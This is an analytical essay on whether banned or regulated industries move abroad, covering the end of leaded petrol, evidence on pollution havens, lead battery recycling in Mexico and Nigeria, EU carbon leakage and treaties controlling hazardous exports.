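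### How a voluntary partnership ended leaded petrol

At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in South Africa, oil companies, environmental groups, governments and scientists formed the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, which UNEP led. Membership was voluntary, and the partnership could not penalise a country that kept leaded petrol. Some founding members were angry that poor countries were still buying a fuel that rich countries had given up decades earlier.

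It began with Africa, where UNEP says its staff and partners did five things:

- They paid for blood tests in countries such as Ghana and Kenya, which found dangerously high levels of lead in children.
- They published the study on engine damage.
- They helped governments to rewrite old air pollution standards.
- They urged importing countries to buy unleaded petrol on the world market if local producers would not make it.
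- They sent oil engineers to help African refineries convert.

Sub-Saharan Africa finished phasing out leaded petrol within about three years. Several countries were already preparing when the partnership started. In early 2003, ITDP listed 22 African countries that had drawn up or were drawing up plans to finish by 2005 or 2006. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition, an international air-pollution body, summarises an evaluation in which many people credited the partnership with starting the change, above all in this region. The opinions of people close to a campaign are weak evidence of its effect, but coordination is a more likely explanation than coincidence for so many countries acting in so short a time.

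Changing imports was probably the most effective way to phase out leaded petrol. A country that buys its petrol abroad can change suppliers without building anything, and by 2003 nearly all the petrol on sale in the world was unleaded, because rich countries had already forced their refineries to change. Wanjiku Manyara of the Petroleum Institute of East Africa, a founding member of the partnership, told UNEP that the campaign showed Africa could "demand clean fuels from suppliers". The campaign also led to closer cooperation between East African countries on fuel. The early bans eased the later ones by making a substitute available, but African governments still had to ask for it.

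The last countries, mostly in North Africa, the Middle East and parts of Asia, took another 15 years. The partnership missed its original target of ending leaded petrol worldwide by 2008, according to The LEAD Group (2011), an Australian campaign organisation. Algeria and Iraq ran state refineries, so their governments could not just tell an importer to order a different fuel. War and isolation probably slowed others, though UNEP says officials in North Korea were eager to switch. UNEP also reports stiff resistance from Innospec in some of these countries. Algeria's government announced in September 2020 that the state oil company, Sonatrach, would stop making leaded petrol, and the country then spent ten months cleaning its tanks and pipelines.

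### Where the figure of 1.2 million deaths comes from

UNEP says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, 125,000 of them among children. Researchers at California State University produced the estimate in a UN-backed study in 2011. UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits* also reported a fall of 90% or more in blood lead levels, 58 million fewer crimes, and savings of $2.4 trillion a year, about 4% of world output. NRDC, an American environmental group and a member of the partnership, called the analysis independent. Milmo, however, describes it as peer-reviewed research carried out for UNEP, which led the campaign that the results favoured.

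Any estimate of this kind compares the real world with one that kept leaded petrol, so it depends on three assumptions. The first is how much lead people would have in their blood without the phase-out. The second is how much of the fall in blood lead came from the change in petrol, since many countries were also removing lead from paint and water pipes. The third is how many deaths from heart, kidney and neurological disease a given amount of lead causes, which researchers know far better for rich countries than for poor ones.

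Experts disagree widely about how many deaths lead causes. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), in *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults*, estimated that lead from all sources killed 5.5 million adults through heart disease in 2019, and that 90 to 95% of the health burden fell on low- and middle-income countries. Their death estimate is six times the figure in the Global Burden of Disease study, a standard reference, which implies that the study's figure is about 900,000. If estimates for a single recent year can differ this much, the estimate of deaths avoided could also be six times too high or too low. The crime figure is even less certain, because it depends on a link between childhood lead exposure and adult violence that researchers still debate.

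The 1.2 million figure covers the whole phase-out, including the United States, Japan and Europe, which finished before the partnership existed. It therefore measures neither the lives the partnership saved in the 86 countries it says it helped nor the lives lost because leaded petrol lasted longer outside rich countries. That delay may well have killed hundreds of thousands of people, but this estimate does not show how many.

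### No government cut off the supply

By 2010 Innospec was the world's only maker of TEL, according to the US Department of Justice. Its factory was at Ellesmere Port, near Liverpool, and its parent company was American. Britain and the United States, which had both banned leaded petrol at home, therefore had power over the firm, but neither appears ever to have barred it from exporting TEL.

Britain required Innospec only to notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, of its TEL exports. In 2013 Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace called on the government to stop them. In 2014 a government trade body named an Innospec manager an "export champion". He had no part in the company's bribery, but he gave up the title once the body learned of the case. In 2017 Unearthed found that Britain still allowed the trade and that the official trade statistics concealed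 where the TEL went.

American law could reach Innospec's sales abroad. One of the offences the company admitted in its guilty plea was selling nearly $20 million of other fuel additives to Cuban power plants through a subsidiary, in breach of the US embargo. The US could presumably have passed a law against selling TEL to Indonesia too. But prosecutors charged the company over how it won its TEL contracts, and no law made selling TEL abroad an offence.

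US competition officials also set conditions on two deals as the industry shrank. Their settlement over the Ethyl deal required Octel and its then parent to give notice before buying any lead additive factory in the world, according to the FTC. When Octel bought Oboadler, officials required it to supply Oboadler's American distributor for 15 years. Both remedies aimed to keep prices low for American buyers, who by then used the additive mostly in aviation and racing fuel. Higher prices abroad would have encouraged refineries to switch away from lead, but encouraging that switch was not the regulator's job.

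Neither government had much reason to ban exports to protect its own citizens, because the lead settled where drivers burned the petrol. A ban would have eliminated jobs at home (Octel had 1,118 employees in Britain at the end of 1998) and protected people in other countries. As in the asbestos trade, governments controlled a bottleneck in supply but did not use it to restrict trade, and the same could happen with AI chips.

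Campaigners proposed cutting off the supply of lead used to make TEL. In 2006 The LEAD Group suggested that mining companies stop selling lead to Innospec, and in 2008 it called for a ban on Australian lead exports for road-fuel TEL. This would probably have failed, since Octel stated in its annual report that lead and its other main raw materials were readily available from more than one source. A TEL factory would have been harder to replace. The FTC judged it difficult or unlikely for a new company to enter the business, and few investors would build a plant for a market shrinking by 15% a year.

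There are two reasons for caution about an export cut-off. First, in 2013, when UNEP listed six countries that still used leaded petrol, Innospec confirmed supplying only Algeria, Iraq and Yemen. Afghanistan, Burma and North Korea may have been using old stocks or importing petrol that already contained lead, but there may also have been another maker of the additive that nobody had noticed. Second, a sudden halt could have left state refineries with petrol that damaged engines, in countries that could not easily afford to import a replacement. An export ban with a few years' notice, and help for the refineries, would have avoided most of this second problem. Nobody tried it, so the case for a cut-off rests on how few other sources there were, since there is no example of one succeeding.

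Innospec's customers set the timetable. The company promised to stop selling TEL for cars by the end of 2012, then 2013, then 2014, and blamed countries that were slow to switch to unleaded. It closed the business on 30 June 2020, after a quarter with no sales for motor petrol (Innospec, 2020).

The Ellesmere Port plant is still running. HSE's *Background document for tetraethyllead* (2025) describes it as the world's only known source of TEL and says it exports everything it makes, now for use in fuel for small piston-engined aircraft. In October 2025 HSE proposed adding TEL to the list of substances that companies need specific permission to use, which would cover blending the additive for export. It expected the listing to do little to speed the phase-out, because no approved alternative yet suits every aircraft. An American partnership of regulators and fuel producers aims to replace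 leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030.

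## What statistical studies find about industry moving after regulation

The cases of asbestos, cigarettes and leaded petrol cannot show how often industry moves after regulation. People remember them because harm turned up abroad, while factories that fitted a filter and stayed where they were attracted no campaigners. Economists have tried to measure how often industry moves across whole economies. Taylor's *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* dates the debate to the early 1990s, when the North American Free Trade Agreement put American and Canadian firms in direct competition with firms in Mexico, where pollution rules were looser.

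Economists have found steadily growing evidence that stricter rules at home push some production abroad, other things being equal. They call this the pollution haven effect. Campaigners tend to conflate it with the pollution haven hypothesis, which says that weak rules outweigh wages, skills, raw materials and all other factors in where firms locate, so that dirty industry gathers in poor countries as trade gets cheaper. That hypothesis has little support.

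### Why the early studies found so little

Early studies mostly compared countries or industries at a single point in time to see whether strict rules went with fewer exports or less investment. They usually found no clear link. One reason is that the conditions that attract an industry can also lead to strict rules. A country with cheap coal and iron ore will have a large steel industry, a lot of smoke and possibly strict rules about smoke. Strict rules then go with high steel exports, even though the rules did not increase the exports.

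Industry averages can also hide relocation. Suppose the dirtier half of an industry spends 5% of its costs on pollution control and the cleaner half spends 1%, for an average of 3%. If the dirtier half moves abroad, the average falls to 1% and imports rise. Anyone looking only at the industry average would conclude that lighter regulation had increased imports.

In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) modeled these distortions and tried to correct for them. They followed US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986, comparing each industry with itself over time. To isolate the part of the cost increase that came from regulation, they used data on which states each industry was concentrated in, since some states faced much more pressure to clean up than others.

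The industries whose pollution-control costs rose most had the largest increases in net imports (imports minus exports). Levinson and Taylor estimate that regulation increased the average industry's net imports by an amount equal to about 10% of the growth in trade over the period. For the 20 industries that regulation hit hardest, they estimate that the increase equalled more than half of that growth. These percentages compare the increase with the growth in trade, not with lost American output, so they are not leakage rates. *Pollution Havens* (2022) points out that this and similar work on US trade also does not measure how much more foreign factories produced or polluted.

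Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2003), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, tested other explanations for the weak early results. Most trade takes place between rich countries, whose rules are fairly similar, and they found stronger effects on trade between rich and developing countries. For most industries, pollution control is a small part of total costs and has no visible relation to trade. The industries with the highest pollution-control costs, which have the most to gain from leaving, also tend to be the least able to move.

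### What American multinationals did

The Clean Air Act made a better test possible. After Congress strengthened it in 1970, the federal government set national limits on several air pollutants, and factories in counties that exceeded a limit faced much stricter rules. Companies in the same industry could therefore face very different costs depending on where their plants were. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) used these differences to study American multinationals from 1966 to 1999.

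The amendments led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by about 9%. The companies did not favour developing countries, as they would have if they had mainly been looking for weak rules, so they probably expanded wherever they already had good reasons to operate.

Hanna counted only what American companies did, so her figures would not include a foreign competitor that took their customers. Levinson and Taylor's trade data would include that competitor's sales, but only those to the United States. Each study therefore misses part of the displacement that the other includes. Both still found a real effect, though it was modest for the average firm or industry.

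### How American factories got cleaner

Pollution from American factories fell for decades while their output rose. Polluting production may have moved to Mexico or China, which would explain the fall. Economists can test this by splitting the change in pollution into three parts.

Total pollution P equals V × Σθz, where V is total manufacturing output, θ is an industry's share of it, z is that industry's pollution per unit of output, and Σ sums over all industries. A change in V is the scale effect, and a change in the shares is the composition, or mix, effect. A change in z, through filters, cleaner fuels or new processes for example, is the technique effect.

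Suppose an economy has two industries, steel and electronics. Steel causes 3 units of pollution per unit of output and electronics causes 1. At first, each industry produces 50 units. Later, total output has grown by 20%, steel's share of output has fallen to 40%, and both industries have halved their pollution per unit.

| Step | Steel output | Electronics output | Pollution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
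| Start | 50 | 50 | 200 | |
| Scale: output grows by 20% | 60 | 60 | 240 | +40 |
| Mix: steel's share falls to 40% | 48 | 72 | 216 | −24 |
| Technique: pollution per unit halves | 48 | 72 | 108 | −108 |

Mix and technique together removed 132 units, of which mix accounts for 24. Offshoring can explain only the mix effect, and perhaps only part of it, since people may have bought more electronics. If steel imports accounted for half of the change in mix, offshoring would have removed 12 of the 132 units, or 9%.

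Levinson (2009), in *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from US Manufacturing*, did this calculation with American data and found that most of the decline in pollution came from technique. The mix effect was smaller, and the working-paper version estimated that growth in net imports of polluting goods could explain no more than about half of it. Earlier work had treated technique as whatever was left over after scale and mix, a remainder that could include errors, so Levinson estimated it directly in *Direct Estimation of the Technique Effect*. Between 1990 and 2008, real manufacturing output grew by a third and pollution fell by two-thirds, so pollution per dollar of output fell by about 75%.

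Carbon dioxide followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Wang (2019), in *Technology, International Trade, and Carbon Emissions from U.S. Industry*, found that industrial output grew 7.9% between 1998 and 2007 while emissions fell 4.6%, and attributed almost all of the reduction to changes in production technique.

This is good evidence that regulation does not usually drive industry out of a country, but weaker evidence about bans. A company facing a pollution limit can install a filter, and most American manufacturers evidently did something similar. No such technique would let a company continue an activity that is banned outright.

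### Battery recycling moves to Mexico

In 2020, the World Bank's flagship report concluded that tighter environmental rules had not driven polluters to developing countries. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) presented car battery recycling as a counterexample. Few earlier studies had traced how a single rule in a rich country affected a poorer one.

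Nearly all the lead in old car batteries is recycled into new ones. Recyclers break the batteries open and melt down the lead, and a badly run furnace spreads lead dust over the neighbourhood. In January 2009 the United States cut the lead it allowed in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. The United States has never ratified the Basel Convention, the treaty on trade in hazardous waste, so it could export used batteries only to Canada and Mexico, with which it had separate agreements.

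The American rule reduced lead pollution at home. Tanaka and colleagues found that lead levels at air monitors near plants that had exceeded the new limit, mostly battery recyclers, fell by 44% relative to levels at monitors near other lead-emitting plants. But American recyclers also produced 13% less lead in 2014 than in 2007, and only 10 of the 15 recycling plants open in 2007 were still running.

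Exports of used batteries to Mexico, which had been flat since 2005, quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test dated the break in the trend to between May and August 2009, just after the rule took effect. Value added at Mexican recycling plants (their sales minus the cost of materials and other inputs) rose by 62% between 2003 and 2008, slightly less than in comparable metal industries. Over the next five years it rose by 243%, while the comparable industries shrank by 2%.

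Mexico had no regular measurements of lead in the air outside its capital, so Tanaka and colleagues studied newborn babies instead. They compared mothers who lived within two miles of a recycling plant with mothers who lived two to four miles away and gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mostly serve poorer families, the share of babies weighing under 2.5 kg rose by 4.8 percentage points near the plants, from 12.8%. Babies there were 38.5 grams lighter on average. There was no significant effect in private hospitals or other public hospitals.

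The comparison is careful, because anything that affected the whole town or hospital would have affected both groups of mothers. Its weak point is timing. Battery exports grew gradually over six years, but the rise in low birthweight appeared at once in 2009 and, if anything, shrank slightly afterwards. If imported batteries caused the rise, one would expect it to grow with the imports. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that public pressure may have made the plants somewhat cleaner, and Mexico did adopt new limits for them in 2015. The comparison also covers the areas around only 26 authorised plants, so a few unusual neighbourhoods could substantially affect the result.

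A second study, *Toxic Recycling* (Litzow, Cecato and colleagues, 2023, preliminary draft), looked at schoolchildren near the same plants. Math scores at schools within two miles fell by 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations after 2009, relative to schools farther away in the same state. The effect was slightly larger in schools downwind of a plant, which makes lead a more likely cause than other changes, such as new jobs drawing families into the area. Unlike the birthweight effect, the effect on scores grew over time, as the trade did. The draft estimates the children's lost future earnings at $16 million to $39 million a year.

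The draft also cites an estimate by campaign groups that Mexican recyclers emit 20 times as much lead as American ones. If that holds for each tonne recycled, and 5% of the tonnage that American recyclers gave up moved to Mexico, the extra lead emitted there would equal all the lead avoided in the United States. So the leakage rate could have been low for production but very high for harm.

Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that 14 American plants could together have met the new standard for $9.6 million a year, or roughly $9 for each tonne of lead the industry produced, when lead sold for well over $1,000 a tonne. Either the estimate was too low, especially for old plants, or a small extra cost was enough to move a business that could easily send its raw material across a border.

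Some of the companies involved kept the business that moved. Clarios, an American battery maker formerly called Johnson Controls, accounted for 68% of the used batteries that the United States sent to Mexico in 2021, according to *Improved Lead Battery Recycling* by the campaign group OK International. A company that ships batteries to its own foreign plant is offshoring in the strict sense, much as Amatex was with asbestos cloth. OK International also measured lead in the soil outside Clarios's García plant at more than ten times the Mexican limit.

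### Recycled lead from Africa

American battery makers have also begun to buy lead from African recyclers. Collectors in Nigeria mostly gather dead batteries locally instead of importing them as waste. Many of the batteries come from the tens of thousands of used cars that the United States sends there each year, and the recycled lead goes back to American factories.

The Examination's *Recycling lead for U.S. car batteries is poisoning people* (2025), an investigation with The New York Times, tested the blood of 70 volunteers in Ogijo, a town near Lagos with at least seven recyclers. Seven in ten had harmful levels of lead, including every factory worker and eight of the 14 children. The volunteers were not a random sample, and worried families may have been more likely to come forward. But according to The Examination's *How we linked the auto industry to lead poisoning in Nigeria* (2025),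 the researchers also tested a few people who lived away from the factories and found practically no lead in their blood. The reporters traced the lead by copying the numbers of shipping containers outside the factories and following them to American ports.

One Ogijo recycler, Green Recycling Industries, installed modern equipment that broke batteries safely and captured the pollution. To pay for the equipment, it had to offer less for dead batteries than its competitors did, so it ran out of batteries and closed in 2025. *Lead-Acid Battery Recycling in Selected African Settings* (Manhart and Adjei, 2026) also describes dirtier operators winning batteries by paying more. In this trade, a recycler's survival depends on how much it can pay for scrap, which may be why such a small cost mattered in the United States too.

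The Examination attributes the trade to three decades of tightening American rules, which drove out domestic smelters. The dates only partly support this. American imports of lead from Nigeria jumped from under 1,000 tonnes in 2019 to 34,300 in 2020, according to Premium Times' *Poor oversight, regulatory failure expose Nigerians to slow death from battery recycling*. That was 11 years after the air standard changed, and the 2020 total was less than 4% of what American recyclers produced in 2014. The loss of American smelting capacity probably helped the trade grow, but growing worldwide demand for batteries would have drawn in African lead as well.

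The buyers are not always rich countries. A Mumbai-based company owned a plant in Mombasa, Kenya, that poisoned its neighbours between 2007 and 2014 and exported its lead to India, according to AP's *Experts warn of rising lead risks in Africa’s solar energy boom* (2026). In 2025 Kenya's Supreme Court awarded about $12 million to some 3,000 residents, around $4,000 each, though activists say the state has been slow to pay. In Nigeria, officials closed five smelters in September 2025 and let them reopen within days. The Examination reported that officials shut factories again after the investigation appeared, and by December were planning blood tests for about 500 people.

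### Carbon leakage in Europe

The European Union's emissions trading system is the longest large-scale test of carbon leakage. Since 2005 it has required power stations and large factories to hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies warned that steel, cement and chemical production would move to countries without a carbon price.

Economists who looked for industry moving abroad after regulation mostly did not find it. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) used the emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported for each region of the world between 2007 and 2014. It found no sign that the 261 companies with plants inside the EU's emissions trading system shifted emissions out of Europe, even to countries with weak climate policy. This is a fairly demanding test, because multinationals already have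 plants elsewhere and should be the quickest to move. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers inside the system with similar ones outside it. The regulated firms cut emissions by 14 to 16% without shrinking, and did not appear to outsource their polluting production.

However, allowances cost less than €10 a tonne for most of the period from 2012 to 2017 and passed €80 only later. Industries that the EU considered likely to move also received most of their allowances free, in proportion to output, so a steelmaker that left would have lost them. These studies therefore show that a low carbon price combined with free allowances causes little leakage. The OECD's median estimate of 3% is consistent with that.

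The EU is replacing the free allowances with a charge on imports, the carbon border adjustment mechanism. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 importers only had to report the emissions from making these goods. Since January 2026 they have owed a charge on those emissions, minus a deduction that matches the free allowances European producers still receive. The deduction is 97.5% of an official benchmark in 2026 and falls to zero by 2034.

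If the benchmark for steel is 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, an importer of steel whose production emitted 2 tonnes per tonne would pay for 2 − (0.975 × 1.4) = 0.635 tonnes in 2026. At €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the charge would be about €51 per tonne of steel, rising to €160 by 2034. For steel made exactly at the benchmark, the 2026 charge would be only about €3. So the charge already falls mainly on the dirtiest foreign producers.

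Trade figures for 2026 cannot yet show whether the charge prevents leakage. Importers do not buy certificates for their 2026 goods until 2027, and they had a strong incentive to bring orders forward into 2025, which would reduce imports in early 2026 regardless of the charge's later effect. The European Commission's October 2025 proposal to cut tariff-free steel import quotas by almost half further complicates the steel figures. Even a lasting fall in imports would not prove that leakage had stopped, because the charge does not help European firms that lose customers outside the EU. A more useful test will come as the EU phases out free allowances and European producers face the full carbon price for the first time.

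### Which industries move

Ederington and colleagues tried to measure how easily each industry can move, using transport costs, the fixed cost of plants and the tendency of firms to cluster together. Their work and the individual cases suggest what to look for when judging whether an industry will move after regulation.

Cheap transport matters most, because a company that moves abroad still has to bring in materials and deliver to its customers. Lead is valuable for its weight, and both the used batteries and the finished metal can go by lorry or ship. The same was true of asbestos cloth and benzidine dyes, but not of asbestos cement.

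Fixed capital holds an industry in place mainly through its existing plants. A company with a paid-off steelworks will keep it running under rules that would have stopped it from building there. When it needs a new plant, it can choose a different country, as Kawasaki Steel did when it put its ore-processing plant in the Philippines. Studies that cover only a few years will tend to miss this kind of movement. Companies can also move more easily in response to a halt on new construction than to a halt on existing operations, which requires them to abandon what they have built.

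For regulation to push an industry abroad, the cost of complying has to be large relative to the profit on each unit. Nine dollars a tonne was perhaps enough in battery recycling, where firms compete over the price of scrap, while many chemical companies could absorb far more. A ban raises this cost as high as it can go. Estimates from ordinary regulation, such as Hanna's 5.3%, are therefore best read as a lower bound on the effect of banning activities that can move, but not those tied to a mine or a local market.

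Finally, an industry can move only if another country lets it in, and that country can later become stricter. Mexico kept its old air standard for six years after the United States tightened its own, then set limits on its recyclers. Nigeria had struggled to enforce the laws that, according to its officials, the Ogijo smelters were breaking, but it began closing factories in September 2025.

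## Whether governments can stop banned goods and plants from going abroad

The country that first restricts a product can try to stop its export without waiting for other countries to tighten their rules, because exported goods have to cross its border first. Some governments have tried this alone and others by treaty.

### Carter's export order lasted 33 days

In the late 1970s, Americans argued over whether companies should sell abroad goods that were too dangerous to sell at home, such as pyjamas treated with the flame retardant Tris. In August 1980 a federal working group published the fifth draft of a policy on such exports. According to Multinational Monitor (1980), a magazine critical of large companies, the draft kept the practice of notifying foreign governments about shipments of restricted products and added a procedure for export controls on a few extremely hazardous ones. In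 the magazine's view, no other major exporting country had attempted anything as far-reaching.

An American legal opinion, *Limitations on Presidential Authority to Control Export of Certain Hazardous Substances*, concluded that President Carter could control such exports for foreign policy reasons under the Export Administration Act, so he did not need a new law. He signed an order on these exports on 15 January 1981, five days before he left office.

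Reagan revoked it on 17 February. *Executive Order 12290* (Reagan, 1981) gave one reason, that the government should apply the Act with "the minimum regulatory burden". The revoked order did not last long enough to show whether it would have reduced exports. If Congress had passed the same policy as a statute, Reagan would have needed Congress to repeal it.

### Europe still exports pesticides it has banned

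The European Union has had export rules for much longer. They sort hazardous chemicals into three levels, according to *PIC*, a guide by the compliance consultancy EcoMundo. Exporters must notify the importing country for some chemicals, wait for its explicit consent for others, and may not export the third group at all. Many pesticides that European farmers may no longer use are not in the third group, so European factories can keep making them for other countries.

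In 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised to end this trade and planned legislation by 2023. It held consultations and began an impact assessment, but in June 2026 it backed away from the promise. A Commission spokesperson told the news outlet Danwatch that an export ban would not necessarily solve the problem and could just move production out of the EU, according to *European Commission backtracks on promise to end EU exports* by PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against pesticides.

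Exports of banned pesticides apparently grew in the meantime. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that notified exports rose from 81,000 tonnes in 2018 to nearly 122,000 in 2024, and that three-quarters went to low- and middle-income countries. The figures come from records obtained by Unearthed and the Swiss group Public Eye. *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it* (Dowler, 2025) called the expansion dramatic.

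The figures may overstate how much the trade grew. Notifications record planned rather than actual exports, and the total rises whenever the EU bans another pesticide that its factories already sell abroad. The EU withdrew approval for chlorothalonil in 2019 and mancozeb in 2020, and it now exports both to Brazil. Some of the increase is therefore probably foreign farmers buying the same pesticides as before.

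In Brazil, Human Rights Watch found that farms often ignore the buffer zones that federal law requires. People in five states described planes spraying pesticides over or beside their communities. Public Eye and Unearthed studied Brazil's poisoning records for 2025. Among cases with an identified product, more than half, over 1,600, involved pesticides marketed by Syngenta, Bayer or BASF. Nearly a third of those cases involved pesticides banned in Europe. But these figures are based on brand, and the companies may have made some of the products outside Europe, where an EU export ban would not apply.

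The Commission is in effect predicting a leakage rate near 100%. A litre of chlorothalonil does the same harm on a Brazilian farm wherever it was made, so an export ban would reduce harm there only if other producers did not fully replace the banned exports. They may replace most of them, because companies in India and China make many of the same older products. The Commission has not published the impact assessment that might support its prediction, as the consumer group foodwatch (2026) complained.

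The campaigners' evidence doesn't settle the matter either. In a July letter, PAN Europe (2026) cited an analysis which found that a ban would do no significant harm to European jobs or the economy, and a legal opinion that world trade rules allow one. Even if both are right, Brazilian farmers could still buy the same chemicals from suppliers outside Europe.

France has gone further on its own, with a 2018 law that banned the production and export of pesticides containing active ingredients the EU has not approved, starting in January 2022. The industry challenged the law before France's Constitutional Council and lost. But the law covered only finished pesticides, so companies could still export the active ingredient for someone else to mix. A company with factories elsewhere in the EU could also supply its customers from there.

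The EU may have more influence through what it imports. On 30 September 2026 its member states agreed a position that would cut the permitted residues of some unapproved pesticides in food to practically zero, according to Világgazdaság's *Kiskaput zárna be az unió* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Bloomberg's. The position covers especially hazardous substances and some that endanger bees or groundwater. A Brazilian grower who wanted to sell to Europe would have to give up those pesticides, whoever made them. This market pressure, which Bradford called the Brussels effect, would affect suppliers in India that an export ban would not. It would not change which pesticides are used on crops that Brazilians eat themselves or sell elsewhere.

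The rule is not yet law. The United States, Brazil, Japan and India have asked the EU to change it, arguing that a pesticide Europe does not need may be justified in another climate.

### One country can block a warning about asbestos

The Commission now appears to favour improving the Rotterdam Convention instead of banning exports, according to a June letter from PAN Europe (2026). Yet in 2025 the EU's representative told the convention's members that existing measures to make it more effective were sufficient, according to the meeting's draft report (Rotterdam Convention, 2025).

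The convention, which took effect in 2004 and has 167 parties, is the main treaty on prior informed consent for hazardous chemicals. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) describes how a chemical gets onto its list:

1. Governments that have banned or severely restricted a chemical notify the convention's staff.
2. If notifications from two different regions meet the criteria, a committee of government-appointed experts recommends listing.
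3. The conference of member countries decides by consensus.

Once the conference lists a chemical, each importing government states whether it will accept shipments, and exporting governments must make their companies follow that decision.

The expert committee recommended chrysotile asbestos for listing in 2006, and member countries agreed that it met the criteria. But a single country can block a listing (Chemistry World, *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*), and several have done so ever since. The table draws on a partial list in Insurance Journal (2011) and on *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019), a statement by the International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile" welcoming the 2019 result. The last two rows come from Kazan-Allen's *UN Convention Defiled* and from *BRS Conventions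 COPs Highlights* by Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025).

| Conference | Countries that opposed listing chrysotile |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam and others |
| 2019 | Cuba, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
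| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia |

Some countries that had opposed listing later supported it. Canada, whose mines had closed, and Iran both spoke in favour in 2023, and Brazil supported listing in 2025 while it was still exporting asbestos. But new opponents replaced them. Belarus opposed listing in 2025, when it had only just joined the convention.

Some countries that oppose listing chrysotile asbestos are not exporters. India, the largest user, could have kept importing asbestos after a listing, but in 2025 it objected that the mineral was important to its economy, as did Laos, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile was harmful.

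In 2023 a group of countries led at first by Switzerland, Mali and Australia tried to get around the veto by proposing a second list for chemicals that had failed to win consensus. Members could add to this list by voting, and it would apply only to countries that accepted it. The proposal received 92 of 132 votes in a secret ballot, seven short of the three-quarters it needed. The United States, which attends as an observer because it has not joined, spoke against the change.

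Two years later Kazakhstan proposed dropping any item from the agenda after three conferences without agreement, which could have ended discussion of chrysotile. It withdrew the proposal, and chrysotile is on the agenda for the next conference. The 2025 conference listed two pesticides that had been stuck for years, carbosulfan and a concentrated form of fenthion, but left eight other chemicals off the list, including mercury and the weedkiller paraquat.

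Listing chrysotile might not have reduced trade much. The EU's representative, who wanted more chemicals listed, cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affected the price of certain pesticides or international trade in them. Listing could still have hurt the asbestos industry. The aid organisation Solidar Suisse and some unions told the 2025 conference that the industry uses the failure to list chrysotile as proof that people can handle it safely. Brazil complained that private certification schemes ban any pesticide the convention lists, which worries countries that export crops.

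### The Basel ban on sending waste to poorer countries

The Basel Convention, adopted in 1989, at first relied on consent for shipments of hazardous waste. In 1995 its parties adopted the Ban Amendment, which bans hazardous waste exports, even for recycling, from Liechtenstein and members of the EU or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to all other countries. No single government could veto the amendment, but it needed many ratifications and took effect only in December 2019. By the 2025 conference, 104 of the convention's 191 parties had accepted it.

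The ban would not have stopped American companies from sending used batteries to Mexico even if both countries had accepted it, because Mexico belongs to the OECD.

Exporters can also avoid the rules if a shipment does not count as waste. A used car bound for Nigeria is a second-hand good when it leaves port, though its battery may need recycling a year later. At the 2025 conference, some governments wanted the convention to recognise "preparing for reuse" as a way of recovering waste. Others feared that exporters would use the label for goods that nobody would repair, and the conference left the question open.

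Old ships are another disputed case. Bangladesh warned that the Hong Kong Convention, a separate treaty on ship recycling, offers less protection than the Basel Convention and that shipping companies could exploit the difference, according to the 1 May issue of Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

Nobody knows how much hazardous waste still reaches poorer countries, because smugglers do not report their shipments and some governments do not report the legal trade. IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, told the 2025 conference that developed countries had illegally exported hazardous waste to Tunisia. On 1 May the conference agreed that a committee could recommend penalties for members that had filed no reports for more than five years. Latin American, African and Arab governments objected, and on 9 May the conference adopted a milder version.

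### The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the strongest design of these treaties because it restricts trade with countries that do not join. Members had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members and stop importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could keep making the chemicals but would lose most of its foreign customers, and would lose more as other countries joined. A company that moved its plant to a non-member would have faced the same barrier. Delegates at the 2025 Rotterdam Convention conference could describe the protocol as universally ratified. The trade limits were not solely responsible, because poorer countries also received extra time and money to convert their factories, and chemical companies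 had substitutes to sell.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Whom it binds | Can one state veto it? | Does staying out cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter's 1981 order | US exporters | Yes, the next president revoked it | No |
| EU pesticide export ban (abandoned proposal) | EU exporters | No, but the Commission can decline to propose it | No, other exporters may gain sales |
| EU residue limits (not yet law) | Farmers abroad who sell to the EU | No | Yes, access to the EU market |
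| Rotterdam Convention | Exporters and importers | Yes, any member can block a listing | Very little |
| Basel Ban Amendment | Exporters in rich countries that accept it | No, but each country can refuse to ratify | Not for refusing the amendment; countries outside the convention need separate agreements to trade waste with members |
| Montreal Protocol | Exporters and importers | No | Yes, trade with members in the chemicals and products containing them |

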